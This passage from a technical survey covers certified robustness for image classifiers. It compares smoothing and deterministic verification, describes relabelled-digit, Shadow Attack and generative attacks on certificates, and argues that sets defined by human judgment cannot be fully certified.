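On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 39.7% of images against rotational blur, 25.0% against defocus blur, 44.6% against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation. The earlier methods in the comparison had no certificates for these four transformations. Accuracy under attack was not much higher, at 45.0% for rotational blur, 25.5% for defocus blur and 49.2% for pixelation. Using a formula still gives better results where a usable one exists. For rotations of up to 10°, GSmooth certified 65.6% and TSS 70.6%, and for scaling by up to 30%, GSmooth certified 54.3% and TSS 58.8%. The experiments covered only small images.

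### Smoothing compared with deterministic proofs

Smoothing has its clearest advantage on large images and networks, because it doesn't have to carry bounds through every layer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes most formal verification as workable only for models much smaller than those used in practice. TSS certified full-sized photographs for a range of rotation angles six times as wide as Super-DeepG covered on TinyImageNet five years later, with higher certified accuracy.

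In 2021, Li and colleagues compared DeepG and TSS on the small images of CIFAR-10. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, DeepG reached a certified accuracy of 62.5% for rotations of up to 10° and 10.6% for rotations of up to 30°. TSS reached 70.6% and 63.6%, usually in less than 200 seconds. Newer deterministic verifiers nearly match TSS's certified accuracy for rotations of up to 10° and are much faster.

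| Method, CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10° | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSS (2021) | 70.6% | usually under 200 | 0.1% |
| FGV, specially trained network (2022 method) | 63.2% | 1.04 | none |
| Super-DeepG (2026) | 65% | 1.90 | none |

The table doesn't show which approach certifies more, because the networks and machines differ and Super-DeepG's figure comes from only 100 images. Its true rate could be from about 55% to 74%. The difference in time is large enough to show which approach is faster, although newer hardware accounts for some of it.

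Ordinary prediction is also faster with deterministic proofs, because they apply to the network as it stands, which labels an image in a single run. One can compute certificates in advance or leave them out. A smoothed classifier has to sample every time it is used. TSS draws one set of noisy copies per image, while the two-layer method of Fischer and colleagues draws a set for every random angle. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time for prediction and certification as the main weakness of smoothing. Using fewer samples saves time, but it either raises the risk of false certificates or leaves more robust images uncertified.

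TSS and the two-layer method both depend on pixel-noise certificates, so better certificates would help both. Fischer and colleagues expected any such gain to improve their results directly. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a new certified radius and tighter confidence intervals for these certificates. Other recent work addresses changes that an angle or a blur radius cannot describe. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) takes its vote over computer-generated views of a radar target and reports higher accuracy under attack than pixel noise gives for the same number of classifier runs. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define the changes it certifies against.

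The claims also differ in strength, since *Position* (2025) notes that a smoothing certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. In TSS, the only source of chance is sampling error, which the user can reduce by taking more samples. DistSPT's certificate also depends on the share of images for which its error bound fails, and GSmooth's also depends on the accuracy of its surrogate. Taking more samples at certification time does not improve either of these.

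## When the certified set is too wide or too narrow

A certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in the perturbation set, but not that the answer is always correct. If the set is too wide, it contains images that people would put in another class, and a certified classifier that labels the original image correctly must get them wrong. The certificate doesn't cover images outside the set, which include some that people would put in the same class if the set is too narrow.

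Even when rotation is the only parameter, no single range is right for all ten handwritten digits. A range of up to 180° is too wide for a 6, because it includes an image that people read as a 9, and a classifier with a certificate for that range must call that image a 6. A range of up to 30° is safe for both a 6 and an 8, but it is too narrow for the 8 because it leaves out the upside-down image, which is still an 8.

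A brightness shift can erase the object. Suppose a photograph shows a white gull against a pale sky, with every pixel value between 0.65 and 0.95. Adding 0.4 raises the values to between 1.05 and 1.35, which a screen shows as plain white. A classifier that receives the unclipped values, as in TSS, can still distinguish the gull from the sky, though a person can't. If the software clips the values first, the classifier receives a white rectangle, and a photograph of a white boat in equally pale colours becomes the same rectangle. No classifier can then have correct certificates for both photographs, because it would have to output both "gull" and "boat" for the same input.

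### Relabelled digits inside a certified norm ball

An invariance adversarial example is an image changed so that people assign it a new class but the model keeps its old answer. Jacobsen (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that making a network robust to small pixel changes can leave it more vulnerable to such images. Tramèr and colleagues then tested this with human judges, counting only changes within a fixed norm ball. Without that limit the attack would be trivial, because any ordinary 3 that the model mistakes for an 8 would count as a changed version of some 8.

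They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large pixel changes. One of those networks is proven to label 87% of the test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. That limit is large enough for an attacker to lighten the black background to 0.4 and darken the white strokes to 0.6, leaving a contrast of only 0.2.

The automated attack started from 100 test digits. For each one, a program searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, and could rotate candidates by up to 20°, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them and resize them. It then moved the test digit's pixels towards the match as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

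Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The 70% rule described earlier determined whether a digit counted as relabelled. The people were reliable, as all of them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| How the images were made | Largest change per pixel | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
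| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

On the automated images with changes of up to 0.4, the certified network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would match the human labels about as often, because people kept the original label on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones.

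The proof is correct, and the network behaved as the proof requires. But the 87% can't be read as accuracy under attack, because the original label is no longer right for many images in the ball. The 12% doesn't describe a typical image in the ball, since someone designed those 50 digits to change class. A certificate is a claim about the worst image in the set, though, so deliberately chosen images are a fair test of it.

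Defended networks without a proof behaved similarly. Among the automated images that people relabeled, an undefended network agreed with the new labels on 33% at a limit of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist pixel changes, agreed on 0% and 8%. These percentages come from only 21 and 37 images, but every defended network in the comparison did worse than the undefended one. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist changes up to different limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

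Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using their own network and 100 of the handmade images. Training against pixel changes of up to 0.3 lowered the network's agreement with the human labels from 80.0% to 57.9%, although accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%.

### Why no radius is right

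It might seem that a smaller radius would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show that it only exchanges one error for the other, unless the distance matches human judgment. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image outside the class:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

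Let ε\*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image of a different class. If the distance metric is misaligned at x, some image x₁ of the same class is further than ε\*(x) from x. A ball with a radius below ε\*(x) doesn't contain x₁, so the classifier may get x₁ wrong without violating its certificate. A ball with a larger radius contains an image of another class, and a classifier that is constant over the ball must get that image wrong.

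In the goldfinch example from the first section, the pineapple version is closer to the original than a slightly brighter copy is, so any ball around the original that includes the brighter copy also includes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same for every collection of photographs that contain small objects, because a change with a small norm can cover a small object.

When the certified ball is too small, the classifier may still be right about images outside it, but there is no proof. A ball that is too large includes images whose correct label has changed, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets them wrong. A distance aligned with human judgment would avoid both errors, but building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, as the next section explains.

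Parameterized transformations partly avoid this tradeoff because their perturbation sets are not balls. A brightness range can include the brighter goldfinch without including the pineapple. The automated attack on MNIST relied on this property, because its rotations, shifts, shears and resizings were supposed to leave a digit's class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues checked this with people and dropped candidates whose class had changed. The range still has to be chosen well, as the upside-down 6 shows, and a later section describes how researchers have tested such ranges on people.

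### How an over-robust network can pass its tests

A network that labels obvious 5s as "3" can still do well on ordinary digits, partly because the test digits are so uniform. Two certificates for different labels conflict only if their perturbation sets overlap, and two balls with a radius of 0.4 overlap only if the digits at their centres differ by at most 0.8 in every pixel. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so two different digits almost always differ by more than 0.8 in at least one pixel. At a radius of 0.5, every ball would contain the same uniform grey image, and certificates for different labels would conflict as they do for the gull and the boat.

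The network must also base its answers on a feature that survives such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In general this number has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well. A change of 0.4 can't raise a black pixel above 0.5 or lower a white one below it, so an attacker who stays within the limit can hardly alter the count.

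They also construct a small mathematical example. Each input has a hidden value z, either 1 or −1, and contains two relevant numbers. The first is z/2, and its sign defines the true class. The second is usually z but sometimes −z. In a carefully cleaned dataset, the two numbers might have the same sign 95% of the time.

An attacker may change each number by up to 0.99, which is enough to flip the sign of the first number, and with it the true class, but not the sign of the second. A classifier that looks only at the second number is therefore right on about 95% of the collection and provably keeps its answers under attack. But the attacker can make its answer wrong every time. A larger test set drawn from the same cleaned collection would contain the same misleading pattern, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

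Training on more varied images weakens such patterns. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often. But those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Rauter and colleagues trained a network on both invariance adversarial examples and ordinary pixel attacks, and reported its accuracy without certificates, as they did for the other networks described here. It reached 79.0% accuracy on pixel attacks and 71.0% on the handmade images, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for the network trained on pixel attacks alone. The method needs human labels for the invariance examples, so they asked ten people to label 500 images. When they instead retrained an ordinary network with the labels that the attack program had assigned, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

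### Photographs

For ordinary photographs, certified norm balls are probably still too small to contain many images that people would relabel. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how much a photograph has to change before people relabel it. They changed photographs of the usual ImageNet size by a limited Euclidean distance, showed each result for 200 milliseconds, and asked people to choose among nine categories such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

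At a distance of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original category. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. These changes were computed with a network trained to resist small pixel changes. Changes of the same size computed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, so the images that people relabel are a small part of the ball and easy to miss.

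The smoothing certificates that TSS uses on ImageNet reach a radius of at most 1.6 with noise of 0.5. If the pixel scales are the same, that radius is about a twentieth of the distance at which nearly everyone's answer changed. Tramèr and colleagues likewise expect the tradeoff to appear on photographs only once networks can withstand much larger changes.

Attacks on the small images of CIFAR-10 already reach this point. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that its best network got wrong. Based on answers from people and the language model GPT-4, the study judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original class. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. To score 100%, a network would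 have to give the invalid images their original labels, even though people no longer see those classes in them.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a frog that looks partly like a deer after each colour value changes by at most 16/255. Standard adversarial training would still require the answer "frog". With one common method, raising the limit on these changes during training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

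Addepalli and colleagues treat the images in one norm ball differently depending on how people would label them. The network should keep its answer on images that still look like the original and follow the human label on those that don't. Nobody can label every training image by hand as it changes, so they substitute two kinds of attack for human labels, one that tends to preserve the image's appearance and one that tends to alter it. This improves measured robustness at 16/255, but it doesn't prove anything about the network's answers on the images that people would leave in the same class.

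### Images that the set leaves out

An attacker doesn't have to start from an existing picture. To fool a car, they could manufacture a new stop sign with a different font and size, which drivers would recognize but no certificate would cover. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that people classify correctly and the model doesn't, however it was made.

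They produced such images with a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers and a requested class into a picture. To attack a classifier, they requested a class, such as the digit 4, and adjusted the random numbers until the classifier labeled the picture as something else. A second classifier had to still classify the picture as a 4, and the numbers had to stay near their starting point so that repeated searches didn't all produce the same picture.

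Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST networks with certificates for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The stronger one had certificates for 94.2% of MNIST digits, so no attack within that limit could succeed on more than 5.8%. They generated 1,000 images for each digit, all of which the network got wrong, and showed each image to five people. For 88.8% of the images, the majority recognized the intended digit.

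The 88.8% figure is the share of the network's failures that people saw as real digits. It isn't the network's failure rate on newly generated digits, because the search kept only failures. The share varied by class, from 57.3% for the digit 1 to 96.3% for the digit 8. Song and colleagues state that the result doesn't break the defence, whose certificates cover only small changes to existing digits.

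Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar attack on high-resolution pictures. Their generator separates "style", which controls features such as colour and pose, from "noise", which controls fine detail, and the attack adjusts one or the other. They tested a smoothed ImageNet classifier on 400 images of each kind, showing cars and cats. Its accuracy was 63.1% on unaltered images, 37.8% on the noise-based ones and 21.7% on the style-based ones.

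In a larger check of 4,800 adversarial images from twelve classes, the majority of three human judges gave the correct label 99.2% of the time. Poursaeed and colleagues don't report certified radii for the 800 test images, so the experiment shows that the smoothed classifier gave wrong labels but not how many of those wrong labels were certified.

An attacker can leave the certified set with small pixel changes if their size is limited in a different norm from the certificate's. *Position* calculates how far a certificate in one norm extends in another. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean ball with a radius of 0.5 contains every change of at most 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 per colour value, or about 2.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 3 steps is still invisible, but it moves the image 0.65 away, outside the ball.

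### Valid certificates for wrong labels

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which produces an altered image that receives its own certificate. In the earlier attacks, the certificate belongs to the original image, or there is no original. The Shadow Attack moves an image out of the original's norm ball and deep into the region where the classifier gives a wrong answer. All the neighbours of the altered image then receive the same wrong label, so the verifier correctly certifies it, though Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificate "spoofed".

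The change has to be large in norm but hard to notice, so the attack favours changes that vary smoothly across the picture, barely alter the average colour, and affect red, green and blue about equally. The result resembles soft shadows. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack also aims to get the same wrong label for as many noisy copies of the image as possible, because the certified radius depends on how often the copies get the same label.

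The table gives the average certified radii that Ghiasi and colleagues report for smoothed classifiers.

| Images | Noise σ | Natural images | Spoofed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed images have larger radii on average than natural images, so a user who accepted only labels with a large radius would tend to reject natural images first. The paper claims the same for ImageNet, but in its figures the spoofed images do not have larger radii on average at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, which may have weakened it.

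Deterministic certificates are vulnerable to the same attack. On nine small CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 8/255, an average of 27.9% of natural images received the correct label and a certificate. After the attack, 33.1% received a wrong label and a certificate.

Researchers can report certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images. Those labels aren't available when a system is in use, and *Position* argues that a certificate then doesn't show whether the predicted label is right or whether someone has tampered with the image. Its extreme example is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 on every input. With noise of 0.5, this classifier has a certified radius of about 0.34 on every image, including static. *Position* also warns that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and it recommends showing them only to trusted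 users.

*Position* considers the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none. It replies that words like "guarantee" lead users to neglect other protections, but it offers no measurements of how users behave. The paper appeared in 2025 and adds no new attacks on certified networks. The experiments with Shadow Attack, generated images and relabelled digits date from 2018 to 2020.

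A certificate for a received image still protects the original's label if the attacker stayed within the certified radius. Shadow Attack works by exceeding that radius. How much a certificate protects therefore depends on whether anything keeps the attacker within it. When human perception is the only constraint, the relevant limit is the human-defined set.

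## Why a set defined by human judgment cannot be certified

With O as the labelling oracle, the human-defined set of an image x is

U(x) = { x′ : O(x′) = O(x) }.

For a photograph of a cat, U(x) contains the same photograph rotated, blurred or darkened. It also contains photographs of other cats and cartoons that people recognize as cats, so all recognizable cat pictures share one human-defined set. A full certificate is a proof that a classifier h gives the same answer on all of U(x).

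A full certificate would avoid the problems of sets that are too wide or too narrow, because U(x) includes every image of the right class and no others. It would also settle what counts as an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three tests that researchers have used for a changed image x′, which compare the new answer h(x′) with the old answer h(x), the true class of x, or the true class of x′. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 and the network still answers "3", only the comparison with the true class of x′ reveals a mistake. Inside U(x) the true class never changes, so all three tests give the same result if h labels x correctly.

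### How the set relates to published definitions

Song and colleagues limit their unrestricted adversarial examples to images that look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) widens the definition to every image with a recognizable class, whether or not it looks realistic. U(x) uses this wider definition.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by the inputs they may submit. U(x) matches the case the paper calls content-constrained input.

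| What the attacker may submit | Example | Relation to U(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | They found no convincing one | A small part of U(x) |
| A given image, changed in any way that preserves its particular content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter | Part of U(x) |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards | May belong to another class |
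| Anything with the required content, such as any picture of a cat | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | U(x) |
| Anything at all | An input that unlocks a stolen phone | All images |

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. The attacker starts with an image that has exactly one correct label and that the model labels correctly. Most people must still give the altered image that label, and the model must get it wrong. People must also rate the altered image, on average, as hardly more modified than original images. This definition excludes images made from scratch, which U(x) includes, and visibly edited images, even if everybody still recognizes the object. Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks with 346 people, and none of the attacks produced images that met the condition on visible modification.

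### Four premises

The argument against full certificates rests on four premises:

1. A proof about every image in a set needs a formal description of the set.
2. People can give the class of one image at a time, but they can't supply such a description.
3. Finitely many answers leave the other images undecided, unless one assumes some regularity that connects them.
4. An assumption strong enough to decide every image already amounts to a perfect classifier.

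Every method covered so far needs a formal description of the transformation. DeepG uses the formula for rotation to bound pixel values, and TSS relies on the rule for combining two brightness shifts. *Generate and Verify* (2020), which concerns networks that estimate quantities from camera images, calls a mathematically well-defined specification a prerequisite for verification.

In 1949, Alan Turing published a proof that a small program computes factorials, which was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition to compare the program with. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers such a proof unrealistic for recognizing cats, because nobody can define that task mathematically, which is also why people use deep learning for it. *CAMUS* (2019) gives a similar example from driving. Stating formally that a car detects all pedestrians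 requires a formal way to tell whether an image contains any, and the pixels alone don't provide one.

Research on misinformation faces the same problem. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) notes that verifiers can certify text classifiers against every substitution from a declared list of synonyms. But someone who spreads a genuine photograph with a false caption leaves the photograph unchanged, so no set of altered photographs describes the attack.

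People reliably answer questions about single images. When Song and colleagues had people label ordinary MNIST images, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels. People can also state general rules, for example that brightening a picture doesn't change what it shows. Researchers can turn such a rule into a formula, but the formula covers only the changes named in the rule, and it may have exceptions, such as the upside-down 6. To define the full set, researchers would need rules that cover every image without exceptions, which they don't have.

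### What finitely many answers can settle

Norm balls extend human labels to new images in a simple way, by giving every image close enough to a labelled one the same label. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a device for "label propagation". These balls cover only a small fraction of all possible images, and Gilmer and colleagues consider the rest hard to evaluate automatically.

How much we can infer from a few judgments depends heavily on the regularity we assume in them. Suppose pictures have three pixels, each black or white, and a judge calls a picture "light" if at least k pixels are white. If we know this rule but not k, two answers can be enough to classify all eight possible pictures. For example, if the judge says that a picture with one white pixel isn't light and a picture with two is, then k must be 2.

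If the judge may make a single exception, we have to ask about all eight pictures, because after seven answers that fit k = 2, the eighth could still be the exception. For black-and-white pictures with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, allowing one exception raises the number of questions from two to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that this also happens with functions much closer to real programs. They study circuits built from threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value. One additional gate can detect a particular pattern in t chosen input bits and override the circuit's output whenever that pattern appears. There are 2^t such patterns, and no input contains two of them, so each labelled example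 can rule out at most one of the altered circuits, and ruling them all out takes at least 2^t examples. If the additional gate is known to be absent, some of the original circuits can be certified with only a moderate number of examples. The same holds for a simplified type of transformer (the architecture behind most language models) after a similarly small enlargement.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ask whether a trained model matches a known target, such as a rule for checking binary addition, but their counting argument also applies when the target is human judgment. Some of the transformers they trained on binary addition passed extensive checks without an error, then failed on a larger test set, often on different inputs from one model to the next.

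The number of possible digital images is finite but far too large for people to label them all. At CIFAR-10 size, there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Even if each label also applied to every image that differs by at most 0.1 in each colour value, covering all images would take at least 5³⁰⁷² labels, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. That assumption is also false near the border between two classes, where a much smaller change can alter the label.

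### A distance that matches the oracle is a classifier

A much stronger assumption would be that we have a distance aligned with the oracle, meaning that every image of x's class is closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues state in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with O.

To prove it, suppose first that we have an aligned distance. Choose one example of each class, a₁ for class 1, a₂ for class 2 and so on. Given a new image x of an unknown class y, measure its distance to all the examples. The example a_y has the same class as x, and every other example a_c has a different one. By the definition of alignment,

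dist(x, a_y) < dist(x, a_c) for every c ≠ y.

The nearest example therefore always has the right class. Ten labelled images, one for each digit, would be enough to classify every recognizable digit without error. (Tramèr and colleagues reach the same classifier through limits of sequences of images. One strict inequality between those limits need not hold, but the lemma doesn't depend on it.)

For the converse, suppose we have a perfect classifier f, which also returns ⊥ for images without a class. Define

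dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise.

Every image of the same class as x is at distance 0 from x and every other image is at distance 1, so this distance is aligned. The ball of radius ½ around x is then exactly U(x).

A certificate doesn't have to use a distance, but the first half of the proof applies to any exact description of the set. If we had a formula to test whether one image belongs to the human-defined set of another, we could test the new image x against U(a₁), U(a₂) and so on, and the test that succeeds would give the class of x.

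Deterministic verifiers need only an enclosure of the set, and for rotation, we can prove from the formula that the enclosure contains every rotated image. For U(x), we would have to prove that the enclosure contains every cat picture, including those nobody has seen. The set of all images encloses U(x), but a classifier is constant on that set only if it gives every image the same label. If a classifier is constant on an enclosure of the cat pictures and on an enclosure of the dog pictures, and labels at least one cat and one dog correctly, the two enclosures can't overlap. Non-overlapping enclosures for all the classes would again form a perfect classifier, because we could classify an image by finding the enclosure that contains it.

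### One correct image per class

The following short derivation, made for this discussion rather than taken from a published theorem, concerns the classifier itself. Suppose h is right on one image of each class and has a full certificate for each of those images. Let x be any image that has a class, and let a be the chosen image of that class. Then x belongs to U(a), so

h(x) = h(a) = O(a) = O(x).

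The first equality follows from the full certificate, the second holds because h is right on a, and the third follows from the definition of U(a). The classifier therefore agrees with the oracle on every image that has a class. Full certificates and one correct answer per class together prove what Albarghouthi calls functional correctness, the kind of property that Turing proved for a factorial program.

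The derivation also shows that a single mistake makes many full certificates false. Suppose h labels 999,999 of every million cat pictures correctly. Each mislabeled picture is in the human-defined set of every correctly labeled one, so h has no valid full certificate for any of the pictures it gets right. Certified accuracy over human-defined sets would be 100% for a class without errors and 0% for every other class.

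Gilmer and colleagues make a related point with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified test images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because it made errors on its own test set.

The nearest published theorem is probably by Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They count a change as adversarial only if it stays within a norm ball and leaves the human judge's answer the same, so their perturbation set is the part of U(x) inside the ball. They assume the judge is Bayes optimal, meaning no classifier makes fewer errors on average. Any classifier that minimizes its ordinary error plus a multiple of its adversarial error is then Bayes optimal too, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict under this definition. If they don't require the judge's answer to stay the same, they need to assume instead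 that the right answer almost never changes within the ball.

The derivation above removes the restriction to a ball and keeps the requirement about the judge. A classifier that is robust on all of U(x) and gets one image of each class right must then have perfect accuracy.

### Disagreement, and models of human judgment

People disagree about some pictures, so O is an idealization. Fazlija and colleagues use the most common human label and exclude originals with more than one valid label. One could define a stricter oracle that returns a class only if 95% of people agree on it, and ⊥ otherwise. Ambiguous pictures then belong to no class, and the classifier may give any answer on them. The lemma and the derivation hold unchanged for this oracle, because neither depends on how the oracle's output is determined.

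Disagreement makes a full certificate for the majority label less attractive. Suppose someone turns a cat into a dog in a hundred small steps. If the majority changes its mind at step 53, the classifier would have to switch there too, even though nothing important happens at that step. The stricter oracle leaves a gap around that point, but somebody must still choose the threshold, which people to ask and how long they see each picture. Viewing time matters because people who see a picture only briefly can make mistakes they would avoid with more time.

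A more serious objection is that human judgment could be modelled. An exact simulation of human vision would be a formal description of O, and the premises do not rule one out. The simulation would be a perfect classifier, but a verifier could still use it. For example, if it took an hour per image, one could try to prove that a much faster network always gives the same answer.

Any model available today is inexact, so a certificate based on it covers the images the model accepts as cats, which are not exactly the images people would accept. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that an attacker could fool the classifier and the model at the same time. Their conclusion that a certificate relying on such a model is always unsound is too strong. If the model errs only by leaving cats out, every image it accepts is still a cat, and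 the certificate is valid for part of U(x). But showing that the model never accepts an image that isn't a cat requires knowing O on images that nobody has labelled. Learned stand-ins for the oracle, the subject of the next section, all have this weakness.

### The case for certifying part of the set

People rarely change their answer when an image changes only slightly, so parts of U(x) are easy to describe. Mangal and colleagues defend norm-ball certificates on this basis. They agree that the general notion of similar meaning probably can't be specified formally, and see this as a reason to certify what can be.

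They prove a theorem about what such certificates guarantee. Suppose the true class of every natural image stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around it. If an attacker changes each image by up to ε, using any strategy, the classifier's expected accuracy on the changed images is at least its certified accuracy on the natural ones. For example, if the classifier labels 60% of natural images correctly and those labels are certified, the attacker can't push expected accuracy below 60%.

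The theorem holds because, for a certified image, no change within the ball alters the classifier's answer, and by assumption no such change alters the true class, so the answer stays correct. The remaining 40% of images can only add to the accuracy. The theorem also assumes that natural images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, but this follows from the assumption that the true class is constant within each ball. If two such images were closer, the image halfway between them would lie in both balls and would have to belong to two classes.

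The guarantee therefore depends on ε being small enough that the labels stay the same. As the previous section showed, a limit of 0.4 on MNIST is too large, while the radii that researchers can certify on photographs are probably small enough.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses. A classifier that fails inside a tiny ball where people's answers are stable is not robust on U(x) either. Methods developed for norm balls can also be used on other sets. For example, a verifier can bound a rotation angle instead of a pixel value. Once a classifier is certified on a ball, no later attack inside that ball can succeed, whereas Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences without proofs that turned out to be weaker than reported.

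But Gilmer and colleagues doubt that small changes matter much for security. They looked for a real attack that would have to be undetectable and found none. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it without knowing anything about neural networks.

They also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, leaving a margin around the digit so that it remained easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. For half of the digits, the network made a mistake within about six tries. A larger radius wouldn't have helped, because balls large enough to contain the images with altered backgrounds would also contain digits of other classes.

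Both papers can be right, because Mangal and colleagues defend certificates for a small ball within U(x), while Gilmer and colleagues consider attacks outside it. A classifier that fails inside the ball isn't robust to changes people would ignore, but success there is only weak evidence that it is robust to larger changes.

### Hardness, and checking without constructing

In Lemma 4, "as hard as" means only that anyone who can solve either problem can easily solve the other. A perfect digit classifier, for example, would immediately give an aligned distance for digits. The lemma doesn't concern computing time, unlike the result that exact verification is NP-complete. Tramèr and colleagues rely on the observed difficulty of classification, which the lemma doesn't prove, to conclude that one can't hope for an aligned distance in general.

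Both problems are easy for some tasks, such as deciding whether more than half of a picture's 784 pixels are white. The set of pictures with the answer "yes" is every picture whose pixel values add up to more than 392. A verifier can work with that inequality, so a full certificate is possible. This approach doesn't work for cats because nobody has a comparable formula for them.

Checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. This works because multiplication is a formal procedure that covers the whole claim. The only available way to check that a cat classifier is perfect is to ask people, and each question covers just one image.

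Back de Luca and Fountoulakis study this situation, in which a finished candidate exists and only needs to be checked. Their lower bounds for checking remain exponential even if a moderate number of mistakes is acceptable. Allowing a fixed error rate makes the task easier, but even a small rate can mean an enormous number of errors. A rate of one in a billion across all black-and-white pictures with 784 pixels would still leave about 10²²⁷ errors. Random testing can provide evidence about how often errors occur, as a later section explains, but a full certificate has to rule out every error.

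### What the argument rules out

If a classifier is right on some images of a class and wrong on others, its full certificates for that class are false. A better verifier or a faster computer can't change this, because the statement to be proved is false.

If a classifier were perfect, its full certificates would be true. But unless people labeled every possible image, proving them would still require a formal stand-in for the oracle, such as a definition of the class, an exact model of human judgment, or enclosures that provably separate the classes. Someone may eventually issue a full certificate for cats, but they would first need a formal solution to the problem of recognizing cats.

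The argument doesn't affect certificates for sets defined by a formula, such as rotations of a photograph by up to 10°. These certificates are useful as long as the set stays inside U(x). A partial specification can also concern something other than changes to one image. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that describes how objects are stacked. Its output should never place A on B, B on C and C on A, and stating this rule doesn't require defining any of the objects.

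Researchers can keep adding such sets and rules, and each one lets proofs cover more of human judgment. But they would need the same missing description of the oracle to show that the certified sets together cover all of U(x).

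## Learned transformations as partial specifications

Some changes to an image have no usable formula but are easy to photograph. When the light in a room moves, shadows and reflections move too, in ways that depend on shapes and materials that a single photograph doesn't record. But a fixed camera can photograph the same scene under many different lights. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) use pictures like these to learn the perturbation set.

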